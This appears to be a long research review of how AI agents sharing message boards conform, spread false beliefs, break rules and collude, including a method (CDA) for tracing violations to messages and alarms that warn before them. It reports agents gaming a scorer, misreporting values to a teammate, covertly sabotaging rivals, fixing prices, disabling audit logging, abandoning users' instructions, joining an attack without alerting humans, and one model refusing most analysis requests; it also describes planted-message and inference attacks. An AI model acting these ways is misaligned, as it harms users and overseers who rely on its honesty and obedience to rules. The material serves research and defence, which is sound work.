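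On a board, every agent can see the same posts. De Marzo and colleagues' set-up is closer to this, because each agent saw every other agent's current opinion. A lead for one side then affects all the agents at once. Seeing the whole group may also change the effect of group size. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) reports that agents with this view stop reaching agreement above a certain size, which depends on the model, whereas Flint and colleagues found that larger groups meeting in pairs usually became more certain of the outcome. The 2024 limit may not hold for newer models. When De Marzo and colleagues tested three models in groups of 20 to 500 agents, conformity stayed about the same or rose slightly as groups grew, and bias tended to fall, so the larger groups should be at least as easy to lock in.

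A real board also differs from a list of agents' current opinions. Some agents post hundreds of times and others only read. Old posts stay up, so the apparent majority can be out of date. Early posts have the most time to influence others, so the first agents to arrive have a good chance of setting the starting majority.

The July agents' mistaken belief in a second check resembles lock-in, but they may have shared it mostly because they had the same poor evidence, rather than because they conformed to one another. Many of them got the idea from the same paper, and none could test it without submitting.

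How the board's software presents the group's views could matter as much as who can see them. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 17 agents positions on a circle. In each of 100 rounds, the agents read a description of where the others were, then moved forwards, moved backwards or stayed put. Nobody told them to gather. GPT-5.4-mini agents gathered in all 12 runs where the description was a short numerical summary, but in none of the runs where it was a table of how many agents were in each part of the circle. With a Claude model and larger steps, agents gathered in every run with the table and in none with the summary.

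The summary left out some detail, so Ezaki and colleagues cannot attribute the whole difference to presentation. Moving around a circle is also very different from holding an opinion. But the experiment gives some reason to expect that agents would behave differently if their board showed a vote count rather than the latest 20 posts, even though both describe the same group.

### Does the gap do any harm?

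A group's choice can differ from what its members prefer without hurting anyone. Nothing bad follows when agents in a word game settle on "his" instead of "her", and Flint and colleagues do not claim that it does. De Marzo and colleagues' definition even counts a group as misaligned if it would naturally drift towards a harmful view but gets stuck on a harmless one.

A group can also improve on its members. El and colleagues' maths results are one example, and Magistrali and Shani provide a less obvious one. They compared two alerts about a backup that were identical except that one was missing a minor log entry. Single agents were slightly more willing to dismiss the alert with the missing entry, at 39% against 34%, which makes little sense. Groups whose members saw only each other's decisions had the more sensible preference, and were 28 percentage points more willing to dismiss the alert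 with the complete record. Nobody could have predicted this from single agents, whose small preference almost vanished when the answers appeared in a different order.

The objection holds for most of these experiments, but the same process can act on questions that have a wrong answer. Dhayalkar included 15 common falsehoods, such as goldfish having a three-second memory. In simulations based on four of the eight models, groups tended to become confident that such claims were true. Results from small groups of real agents matched the simulations. Twelve agents running on Qwen2.5 7B ended with an average confidence of 0.73 in false claims, while twelve running on Llama 3.1 8B ended at 0.14.

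This happened because the agents' confidence rose slightly in each exchange, and the increases added up over many rounds. For the two smallest models, the increase was about as large for false claims as for true ones, so those agents were agreeing whether or not a claim was true. How the agents were connected made little difference. In the groups of 12, changing the network moved the final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

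These were small models, with at most nine billion parameters, and far less capable than the ones that used the July board. Dhayalkar also assigned the agents their starting confidence, so the results show that discussion can move a group towards a falsehood, but not that each agent would have rejected the falsehood on its own.

A firm rule may be harder to shift than a mild preference. In another test, Magistrali and Shani told the agents they must not dismiss an alert if a required record was missing. A single agent obeyed almost perfectly. When six of the 12 agents kept dismissing such an alert without giving reasons, the single agent's answers closely predicted how the other six behaved. When those six also argued for dismissal, the other six dismissed it more often, and a forecast based on counts of decisions, which couldn't account for the content of the arguments, was off by about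 four percentage points.

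## Can harmless messages add up to a violation, and does removing some of them prevent it?

The agents that argued for dismissing alerts openly pushed for something the rules forbade. A board can also lead an agent to break a rule even when no post suggests doing so. In Chidichimo's backup example, a complaint about a slow backup job and a report that yesterday's copy is intact together lead an agent to switch the backups off. Chidichimo's method for tracing such decisions, Collective Dependence Analysis (CDA), deletes different combinations of messages and measures how strongly the agent still favours the forbidden action.

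In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out that someone reading a transcript cannot distinguish a message that caused a failure from one that merely came before it. They argue that investigators should rerun the agent from the same point and change only the suspected part of its history. CDA does this for one decision at a time.

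### Necessity and sufficiency

CDA needs a decision with two possible answers, such as switching backups off or leaving them on. The agent's instructions stay fixed, and the messages are removable. For any set of messages S, the model reads the instructions and S, and its probabilities for the next word show which answer it favours:

g(S) = log₂(probability of the forbidden answer / probability of the permitted answer)

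The support for the forbidden answer, h(S), is g(S) limited to the range from 0 to 4. If only the forbidden and permitted answers are counted, a support of 0 means that the model gives the forbidden answer a probability of at most 50%, and a support of 4 means at least 94%.

If M is the full set of messages, two numbers describe each message i:

necessity = h(M) − h(M without i)

sufficiency = h({i}) − h(no messages)

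Necessity is the support that disappears when someone deletes the message. Sufficiency is the support that the message supplies when it is the only one on the board. Together they separate four patterns:

| Pattern | The agent acts if it sees | Necessary messages | Messages sufficient alone | Smallest removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | A | A | A | A |
| Joint | A and B | A and B | None | A or B |
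| Redundant | A or B | None | A and B | A and B |
| Mixed | A, with B or C | A | None | A |

The backup example is joint if the agent needs both reports. If another agent also confirms that the copy is intact, the pattern becomes mixed, because deleting one confirmation leaves the other.

Redundancy is the easiest pattern to miss. In an invented example, g is −2 with no messages, 1.5 with either of two messages alone, and 1.8 with both. The probability of the forbidden answer is then 20%, 74% and 78%. h cannot fall below 0, so the three values of support are 0, 1.5 and 1.8.

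Either message is enough on its own, with a sufficiency of 1.5, or 3.5 on the unlimited scale. Each has a necessity of only 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.3, so an investigator who tested one message at a time would have cleared both. CDA counts a removal as effective if it takes away at least 70% of the support that the messages added, or 1.26 here. Deleting one message takes away 0.3 and deleting both takes away 1.8, so both have to be deleted.

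Fifty messages have more than a quadrillion possible combinations, so CDA first makes a shortlist. One search starts with an empty board and restores each message it can without bringing back the support. Removing the messages still missing at the end is enough to eliminate the support. A second search adds messages until the support returns, then drops any that aren't needed to keep it. CDA tests every combination of up to eight shortlisted messages and picks the smallest effective removal. It also reports an explanatory group of every message in any minimal sufficient combination or minimal removal. Chidichimo then reruns the agent without the selected messages to see what it does.

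### Three tests of removal

In the first test, Chidichimo planted supporting messages in 2,520 conversations about backups, audit logging, access and payments. The deciding agent was a Llama 3.3 70B model. In 1,670 of the conversations, it favoured the forbidden action and the messages had increased its support for that action.

In the second test, Llama agents wrote their own messages while preparing to deploy software under a rule that audit logging must stay on. They switched logging off in 503 of 2,400 decisions. The rate was 40% when they had an incentive to switch it off, 13% in neutral conditions and 10% under pressure. Of the 503 violations, 485 qualified for analysis. In another task, the rule was that agents could approve requests only after an independent desk had verified them, and none of 1,800 decisions broke it.

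The third test used Terrarium, the blackboard system built by Nakamura and colleagues. Terrarium gives agents a shared task whose score researchers can compute exactly, so they can measure how much an attack lowers it. In its meeting task, ten agents with private preferences post on blackboards during a planning phase and then book time slots. In the first experiments, attempts to extract private information or overload an agent's context succeeded every time, but attempts to spoil the schedule did little damage. Three rounds of tampered messages lowered the average score from 81.8 to 79.1 out of 100, a drop smaller than the usual variation between runs.

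Beliefs were easier to change. In *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a later project built on Terrarium, several agents repeated the false claim that a participant was away all week. Belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents repeating it, although the claim did less damage to the meeting schedule. Chidichimo obtained private Terrarium logs containing similar false claims and analysed 220 cases in which an agent had believed them.

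The table shows how often the unwanted behaviour continued after different deletions.

| Messages deleted | Planted conversations | Agents' own conversations | False answers in Terrarium |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 98% | 58% |
| CDA's selection | 6% | 9% | 2% |
| The most necessary message | 45% | 64% | 50% |
| Random messages, as many as CDA chose | 88% | 92% | 41% |

When CDA removed messages from the agents' own conversations, the agents also decided correctly whether to deploy 79% of the time, up from 20%. So they did not simply stop acting when they lost information.

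The fall to 2% in Terrarium is less impressive than it looks, because CDA deleted an average of 8.2 of 16.8 messages, and removing half of a conversation at random already had a sizeable effect. All 220 agents had originally believed the claim, but when Chidichimo asked again with nothing deleted, they repeated it only 58% of the time. The right baseline for the 2% is therefore 58%, since the drop from 100% to 58% happened without CDA.

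Pakhomov and Nijkamp found a similar problem when they saved and restored a test environment. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools rarely failed and in 20 of 24 when tools failed more often. The saved state had left out the random-number generator's position. To show what deleting a message achieved, researchers therefore need to compare the result with a rerun in which nothing was deleted.

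### Adding up or repeating

Of the 485 violations in the agents' own conversations, 61% were redundant, 17% mixed, 17% single and 5% joint. After the most necessary message was deleted, the violation rate was still 93% in the redundant cases but only 5% in the single ones. When three redundant messages were planted, deleting one had almost no effect, with violations still at 99%, while deleting the messages CDA selected reduced the rate to 10%.

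Chidichimo classes the redundant, joint and mixed cases, 83% of the total, as collective. This is a broad use of the word, because in a redundant case one message can restore most of the support by itself, at least with the messages outside the shortlist still in view. The other copies make the violation harder to prevent, but the agent doesn't have to combine them. Only the joint and mixed cases, 22% of the total, needed a combination of two or more messages.

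Combining messages was also difficult for this model. Across all the planted conversations, including those excluded from the main analysis, it broke the rule 99% of the time with a redundant pair, 43% with two messages that it had to combine, and 12% with three. More capable models can probably combine more messages. Chidichimo asked GPT-6 Astra to find the planted messages, and it named exactly the right ones in 2,516 of 2,520 conversations. But a model that can combine the messages may also be better at noticing the rule.

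Agents combine facts more successfully when they know what to look for. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) divided private information among several agents so that none held anything sensitive. One agent might match customer numbers to names, another list purchases, and a third hold insurance claims. Together, their answers could reveal that a named customer with no diagnosed heart condition was checking for one. An attacking agent that already had a correct plan for combining the answers succeeded in more than 60% of sensitive cases when the other agents' only defence was basic reasoning.

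Blocking such questions can make agents less successful at harmless tasks. In one defence, agents tried to infer the questioner's aim. They blocked 89–97% of sensitive questions, but their success rate on harmless tasks fell from 64–76% with basic reasoning to 53–62%. When agents pooled what each had been asked and any one of them could veto an answer, they blocked 86–90% of sensitive questions and succeeded on 66–70% of harmless tasks.

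True statements can also lead a reader to an unsupported belief when the reader has no plan. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) had agents select and arrange truthful posts so that readers would infer a rumour that no post stated. In one feed, a police officer was present when an attack began, and a later post reported the officer's death. A reading agent concluded that the officer was the first victim, although the feed did not give the order of the deaths. Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumours.

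Deleting a single post usually did not change the verdict. In a separate test of six smaller models, deleting the most influential post reversed the verdict in 15.5% of feeds, compared with 4.8% for a random post. When five agents read the same feed and voted, they still accepted 60–75% of the rumours, because they had made the same inference and their agreement added no evidence.

Permitted actions can add up in the same way. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes agents doing each other favours that are each allowed but together bypass the intended workflow. These favours were frequent even though the agents had separate goals and no explicit incentive to cooperate, and some harmed teams that were not present. An approval process can therefore fail even if every agent stays within its permissions.

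### Warning before the agent acts

Chidichimo also used CDA as an alarm. The alarm combines the deciding agent's probability of taking the action with a filter that discards cases in which one message supplies more than half of the added support on both measures. The table compares it with model judges that read the policy and the same conversation before the action. Precision is the share of warnings that were followed by a violation, and recall is the share of violations that had a warning.

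| Source of warning | Precision, best case | Recall, best case | Precision, preset threshold | Recall, preset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDA alarm | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, excluding refusals | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

In the best case, the number of warnings was based on the actual number of violations, which nobody would know in advance. The preset thresholds, which came from neutral runs, are a more realistic test. Astra's recall of 0.01 mostly reflects a badly placed threshold, since the uncertainty range extends to 0.72.

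The alarm had an advantage because it used the deciding model's own probabilities. In the logging task, those probabilities had a precision of 0.96 even without the filter. Precision fell to 0.34 when Chidichimo included the request task, probably because agents in that task were often about to approve something legitimate. The filter removed most of these false alarms, but it would also discard a violation that depended on a single message. It is uncertain how well the filter would work on a different mix of tasks.

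The alarm also sounds only just before the action. When the judges could see the action itself, their precision was 0.97–0.98. An operator who can hold an action for review may therefore do as well by having a model read it.

### Is a strong reader enough?

Chidichimo also asked models to read the full conversation and the agent's action, then choose which messages to delete. In the planted conversations, deleting every message Astra named left violations at 3%, half as many as CDA did. In the agents' own conversations, both methods left violations at 9%. CDA deleted 2.7 messages on average and Astra 5.4, but deployment decisions were correct 89% of the time after Astra's deletions, compared with 79% after CDA's. When Chidichimo asked Astra to delete as few messages as possible, it deleted 2.8 and left violations at 16%.

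CDA therefore has fewer advantages over a strong reader than its headline results suggest. It makes smaller deletions in some settings and shows whether messages are redundant or joint. It also avoids the problem of refusals, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 declined at least 85% of the requests about the agents' own conversations. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp's objection to reading transcripts is weaker when an investigator tests the reader's choices by rerunning the agent, as Chidichimo did for both CDA and the reader.

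### Long boards and partial explanations

CDA needs someone to specify the action in advance and cannot judge whether that action breaks a rule. Chidichimo tested this with decoy conversations in which the names did not match, so the two messages might be about different systems. Gemini and Astra distinguished these decoys from real violations much better than CDA did.

It also requires the model's internal probabilities, which companies often do not expose. Another model can sometimes be used instead. In Terrarium, Llama supplied the scores for agents that ran on GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2. The alternative is to sample the agent's answer repeatedly, which gives less stable results. Chidichimo repeated the analysis of 40 decisions twice, with ten samples per combination. Among cases that qualified in both the original and the new run, the two new runs chose exactly the same messages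 as the original 63% and 41% of the time.

CDA works less well as the number of messages grows, which is a more serious problem for message boards. With 100 messages, its removals reduced the violation rate from 47% to 3%, but with 200 messages the rate after removal was still 21%. At that length, CDA usually deleted two of three redundant copies and missed the third. In a small trial with 500 messages, the rate fell only from 33% to 18%, and each analysis took about 43 minutes on one high-end processor. With Astra's selections, the rate was 3% or less at all three lengths. The July board held more than 70,000 messages and files, far more than in any of these tests, although no agent would have read all of them before making a decision.

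CDA often misses part of a joint group. On the two tasks Chidichimo used to develop the method, it identified the exact group for 77% of joint pairs and 68% of triples. On the other two tasks, it did so for 62% of pairs and none of the four triples that qualified. Missing part of a group matters less for prevention, because deleting one essential message is enough, but an investigator could overlook an agent that contributed to the violation.

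It is also hard to tell who influenced whom. The explanatory group contained another agent's message in 74% of violations and only the deciding agent's own posts in the rest. Chidichimo raised the figure to 95% by checking what those posts had drawn on. But this tracing tends to include sources unrelated to the violation, so 74% is the safer figure.

### When the agent was right

Removing the messages that support a decision can also undo a correct one. Chidichimo applied CDA to recorded rounds of *Among Us*, a game in which crewmates try to vote out hidden impostors. In 130 cases where an agent had voted against a fellow crewmate, the removals reduced votes for that player from 89% to 39%, but 63% of the new votes still went to some crewmate. When Chidichimo did the same to 266 correct votes, votes for the impostor fell from 92% to 54%.

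The same happened in a task-allocation test where some agents tried to steer others into worse assignments. CDA's removals made agents less likely to repeat a poor choice, from 82% to 60%, but reduced their likelihood of repeating the best available choice even more, from 97% to 55%.

Hu, He and colleagues found a related problem with judging posts by their influence. They built artificial worlds in which they knew whether a set of posts established a claim. Models responded similarly to individual posts whether the posts proved the claim or only hinted at it. An influential message may therefore be the best evidence on the board, so someone has to check what it says before deleting it. In Colosseum, having agents verify claims instead of trusting each other's messages significantly reduced the spread of the false travel story. Such a check also applies to every copy of a claim, including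 later ones.

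## What goes wrong when agents are openly given a board for legitimate work?

Most of the boards described so far were either unsanctioned or carried messages that researchers had planted. Developers also give agents a board simply to improve their work, and those groups go wrong too. They show all three kinds of failure in Hammond and colleagues' taxonomy: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) points out that such a taxonomy doesn't show which rules of interaction produce a failure. Finding that out requires experiments that change one thing at a time, and only some of the experiments below do that.

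### What a forum is good for

In Anthropic's search for security flaws, the 45 agents with a forum reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and valid. The forum agents, which ran on Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the word fragments that models produce), or about 100,000 per flaw. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million tokens, or about 310,000 per flaw.

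This advantage largely disappears when counting only flaws in the core code, which the independent agents were told to search. About half of the flaws the forum agents found were elsewhere. Anthropic did not test independent agents that could search anywhere, so it is uncertain how much the forum contributed. The forum agents did build tools and specialise in particular kinds of flaw. They also missed at least nine of the flaws that the independent agents found, since the two lists had only 12 in common.

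Building a program is harder for a loosely organized group than searching for flaws, where an agent that misses one doesn't spoil anyone else's work. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Each group had a forum and a shared code repository, where agents proposed changes to merge into the main version. In groups of 80, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but they merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted and the agents gave up on them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on one another's files and still merged most changes.

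All the games were bad. They ran at unplayable speeds, and nobody could understand the controls. Assigning roles, or making one agent the chief executive, made little difference.

### The same idea many times over

Like the agents that chose the same name for their code branch, agents in other tasks made the same choices as each other. In a writing workshop where Anthropic set no subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group had to make something impressive, more than half of the agents chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have compared notes.

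This does more damage when agents share something scarce. In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with programs that checked for an opening 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

That failure is an argument for a board, and Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules. But talking is not always enough. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but everyone loses if all defect. The agents could communicate but still settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment. Agents from different developers, with different histories, would probably vary more than these copies of one model.

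### A decisive fact that the group ignores

A board also fails if no agent posts the important fact, or if one does and the others don't change their minds. Anthropic tested this by giving groups of four agents a choice between two options, in scenarios such as hiring or buying property. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option. Other facts, each known to only one agent, showed the alternative was better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

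Groups of agents running Mythos 5 chose the better option in about 85% of 400 runs. Groups running the other models did so in 17–36%, which is worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose the better option.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) found a similar gap with 15 models from other developers. In one task, a group must choose between a hill, a town beyond a tunnel and a city beyond a bridge. Every agent knows that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails up the hill. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. These two facts rule out the bridge only when combined. Across 65 such tasks, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the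 facts did so 80.7% of the time. Larger groups did worse.

Discussion did help. On three tasks used to check the method, GPT-4.1 agents were right 0.8% of the time before talking and 23.3% afterwards. People improved from 12.5% to 38.5% but were still usually wrong, so this weakness isn't unique to AI. The agents could use a fact once someone had stated it, but they seldom asked what the others knew.

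It is unclear whether better models will fix this. Anthropic concludes that performance rises with a model's intelligence, but most of the rise comes from Mythos 5 alone. In the 65-task study, neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well groups of that model would perform.

Simply making agents readier to believe a lone dissenter would help them with hidden facts, but it would also make them easier to deceive. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent made decisions, such as which route to take, from the reports of four scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle catch the liar by its contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy at choosing routes stayed near 85%, while that of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

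Agents may also defer to rank. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) passed a medical case along a chain of five agents. The second agent recommended the treatment that the guidelines supported. The third played a biased senior doctor and recommended a worse one. The chain chose the worse treatment in all ten runs when the instructions for the last two agents described the third as highly experienced, and in no runs without that description. The instructions that included the description also warned that authorities can be wrong.

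A majority can have a similar effect. In another of their tests, seven agents relied on popular outlets and three on specialist sources to judge a false news story. The agent that summed up their views called the story true in six of ten runs. These trials were small, and some of the models are old. Huang, Jiang and Wang's summary page, *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), lists GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

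### A separate agent for every user

The agents in those groups were all trying to reach the same answer. As more people send agents to do their errands, agents will increasingly meet others that work for someone else. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a team with one agent per user to a single agent that served everyone. In each of its 77 scenarios, spread across four settings, the users had to share something that could not fully satisfy them all.

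In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget. In the second, four programmers want changes merged before a release deadline. In the third, a fully booked clinic can fit in an urgent patient only by moving someone else's appointment. In the last, a group places a joint food order or books a trip, and one member has a special request that affects the others. The table gives the results for two Claude models. Agents in the teams could message each other.

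| Setting | What the score measures | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code release | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |
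| Group order or trip | Final orders that honour the special request | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

The teams did worse in every setting, but the messages were not necessarily the cause. When Paliskara and colleagues removed messaging, the score for the computing budget fell to 7% for Opus 5 and 2% for Sonnet 5, and teams rarely met the special request. Most of the decline there came from splitting the work among agents, and messaging made up for some of it.

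The clinic is the exception. In the runs that allow a fair comparison, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time without messages and 69.5% with them. For three of the other four models, teams did at least as well without messages. But agents in the clinic could always read shared patient notes and a shared calendar, so they had a kind of board even without messages. Adding messages as a second channel hurt the Opus 5 teams.

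Much of the loss came from poor coordination. In the computing setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 82% to 25%. No agent took responsibility for deciding whose work mattered most. The code-release teams merged the more valuable of two changes first in 19–49% of cases, while the single agent did so in at least 97%.

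Messages also arrived too late. In the group orders, someone had nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the request in its context in only 47–67% of the completed runs, depending on the model, often because it had placed the order before the message arrived. When the agent had the request in its context, the final order included it 56–68% of the time, compared with 19–36% otherwise. Team leads, stricter instructions and a check for unread messages each recovered some of the losses in particular settings.

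Teams sometimes failed to book a patient even when they had the facts. When the details came in over several calls, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end for 80% of the patients whom Opus 5 teams failed to book. The agents tended to offer these patients a later day rather than move a routine appointment.

### When instructions conflict

Some agents in these teams went further and interfered with one another. In the computing setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without agreement 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a developer who looked only at the group's total score might have counted those runs as successes.

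In the group orders, agents overrode the special request at least once in 65–77% of runs, for example by removing the item the user had asked for. In more than half of runs, Claude agents also made claims about people that their information did not support, according to a Claude model acting as judge. Paliskara and colleagues did not check this judge against human readers, and they do not claim that either behaviour caused the poor results.

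These conflicts were mild because a compromise was always available. In an Anthropic test, three agents were converting one program into three different languages, and only one of them could get what its instructions demanded. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they sabotaged one another's work, sometimes covertly. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model. In most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent shut the others out or the conflict did not end. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce.

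In many of the truces, agents worked out from each other's notes that they had conflicting instructions rather than hostile aims. They apologised, removed what they had planted and asked for a human to decide. More capable models were not consistently gentler, and Mythos agents often shut the others out before making peace. The results show that agents can use written messages to end a conflict, but Anthropic did not compare runs with and without a forum, so we can't tell how much sooner agents would end one with a board.

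Agents can also reach a truce without involving the humans they work for. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed, without authorisation, to settle their dispute by holding a contest and keeping whichever version of the program ran fastest. One agent privately looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language. It won, and the losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

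Conflict can be less visible when one agent controls what another knows. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, two agents explored a grid for points. Both had instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own second. Only the first agent could see the map, and it passed the values of the target squares to the second, which had no way to check them. The first agent misreported 72 of 128 values, often making a mediocre square look good and a good one look mediocre. In the printed example, it then took the good squares itself. A board on which the coordinator posted the true values would have removed the opportunity to misreport them.

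### Cooperation at someone else's expense

Agents that are supposed to compete in a market can collude instead. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents sell the same product in a Bertrand game, a standard model in which the cheapest seller gets the customers. The agents all paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel began to collude almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin".

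When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Identical prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an agreement, because sellers competing hard on the same product also end up charging the same price. Still, given this result, it is hard to see how a developer could prevent collusion by closing the chat, since a market needs some kind of price list and sellers can use that list as a board.

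Huang and colleagues found collusion less often. Three sellers, each with costs of 10, posted prices and short public messages for ten rounds. A run counted as collusive if prices drifted upwards or the market price stayed at 15 or more. This happened in one of five runs with plain instructions, none of five with advice to value long-term returns, and three of five when the agents also had a patient, reward-seeking persona. With so few runs, the differences between the three versions could easily be due to chance. Rising prices are also weak evidence of collusion, since agents might raise prices for a while to see what happens.

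Two agents can also combine against a third. In another of their experiments, agents A, B and C queued for one processor. Each had to run a six-hour job and then a four-hour job, but only 20 hours were cheap. An agent that finished a job could move another to the front of the queue. In four of six runs, A moved C ahead of B, and in one A reasoned that it was "creating an ally". When the favour was free, C tended to return it, and B never finished.

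Huang and colleagues call this monopolisation, and for B it was, because the alliance harmed B's chances. But the alliance also got more work done than the three agents would have by keeping to the queue. In the queue, their first jobs would have used 18 of the cheap hours, leaving too few for anyone's second job. None of them could afford that job at the full price, so nobody would have finished.

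### Cheats and objectors among mathematics agents

Google DeepMind's experiment with 100 mathematics agents is harder to classify. As Clark describes it, the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 71 problems to solve, and were explicitly told not to cheat. They shared a public board, private messages, and a library that published every accepted proof. After 57 minutes they had correctly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the scorer, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

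Most of the agents (62%) never noticed the trick. Another 24% refused to cheat and objected. The remaining 14% cheated, 9% readily and 5% after hesitating. Some of the hesitant ones saw bogus proofs pass and decided that the threat of punishment was a bluff. Others had lost honest work, because a problem left the pool as soon as any agent got a proof accepted.

They achieved very little. One agent stopped work in protest, another used the public board to denounce the cheating, and several sent the organisers proposals for fixing the scorer. But nobody was reading the organisers' channel in real time, and agents had no way to dispute a proof or remove it from the library.

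Over 90% of the agents already established on the July board joined the attack on Hugging Face, and none alerted a human. DeepMind's agents behaved very differently, perhaps partly because they had a channel for complaints, whereas some of the July agents saw no way to report anything. But the models, tasks and instructions were different too, and DeepMind's figures come from a single run.

The agents that cheated were competing for the same problems, not colluding in the ordinary sense. The trick first spread because the library published their work automatically, though some agents later passed it on in messages. This is closer to the copying in Vaid's experiments than to price-fixing.

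### An earlier test with and without a board

Few of these studies compare the same agents with and without a board. Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, did so with models that are now old. They placed 225 agents in nine city blocks with room for 50 each and let them move. An agent's satisfaction depended on how full its block was. If ρ is the share of places taken,

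satisfaction = 2ρ if ρ ≤ 0.5, and 1.5 − ρ if ρ > 0.5

Everyone is best off if all blocks are half full. But suppose one block has 20 residents and another has 30. An agent that moves from the first to the second raises its own satisfaction from 0.80 to 0.88. Each of the 19 agents it leaves behind loses 0.04, and each of the 30 it joins loses 0.02, so the city's total satisfaction falls by 1.28. The agents' instructions were to consider both their own satisfaction and the total.

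In half the experiments, agents could also post anonymously on a board and like each other's posts. The less popular half of the posts disappeared after each round. The table shows the shares of moves that raised the total (helpful) and lowered it (antisocial).

| Model | Helpful, no board | Helpful, board | Antisocial, no board | Antisocial, board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 11.8% | 23.2% | 17.5% | 19.1% |
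| o3-mini | 10.7% | 10.4% | 54.5% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.3% | 42.7% | 33.3% | 42.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53.1% | 38.1% | 9.3% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.4% | 84.6% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.3% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The paper presents the board as making the more selfish models more altruistic, which fits o1-mini fairly well. Its agents gave 1,981 likes to an appeal to keep the blocks balanced by staying put, and the city reached 93% of the best possible total, compared with 86% without the board. But with o3-mini, the board reduced antisocial moves without increasing helpful ones, and with Qwen it increased both. Some of the percentages seem to come from very small counts (92.3% is 12 out of 13), so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

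DeepSeek-V3.1 was the exception, with antisocial moves rising from 9.3% to 41.7% when it had a board. The whole increase came from moves that left both the agent and the city worse off, which rose from 3.1% to 36.2%. Moves that benefited the agent at the city's expense did not become more common, so selfishness does not explain the increase. The agents still ended with every block exactly half full, as they had without the board.

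## Did the board cause the misalignment, or gather agents that were already misaligned?

The board probably did some of both. Most agents that found the July board were already looking for a way to cheat, so the board did not give them that idea. But it supplied methods and a target that most of them would probably not have found alone. It is harder to say whether the board also made them more willing to break into another company, because nobody has compared them with similar agents that never saw it.

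### How agents reached the board

In the typical case METR describes, an agent with an impossible task began looking for a way to cheat. Because the tasks involved existing software, it often turned to the software store, where it saw traces of other agents. PHASEONE10841 spent about seven hours testing what it could do there before it asked for help.

Anderson infers that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. If so, the board gathered agents inclined to cheat rather than making them that way. These agents may also have been easier to influence, since the others' example justified what they were already doing. Anderson suggests this could explain why there is no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the group.

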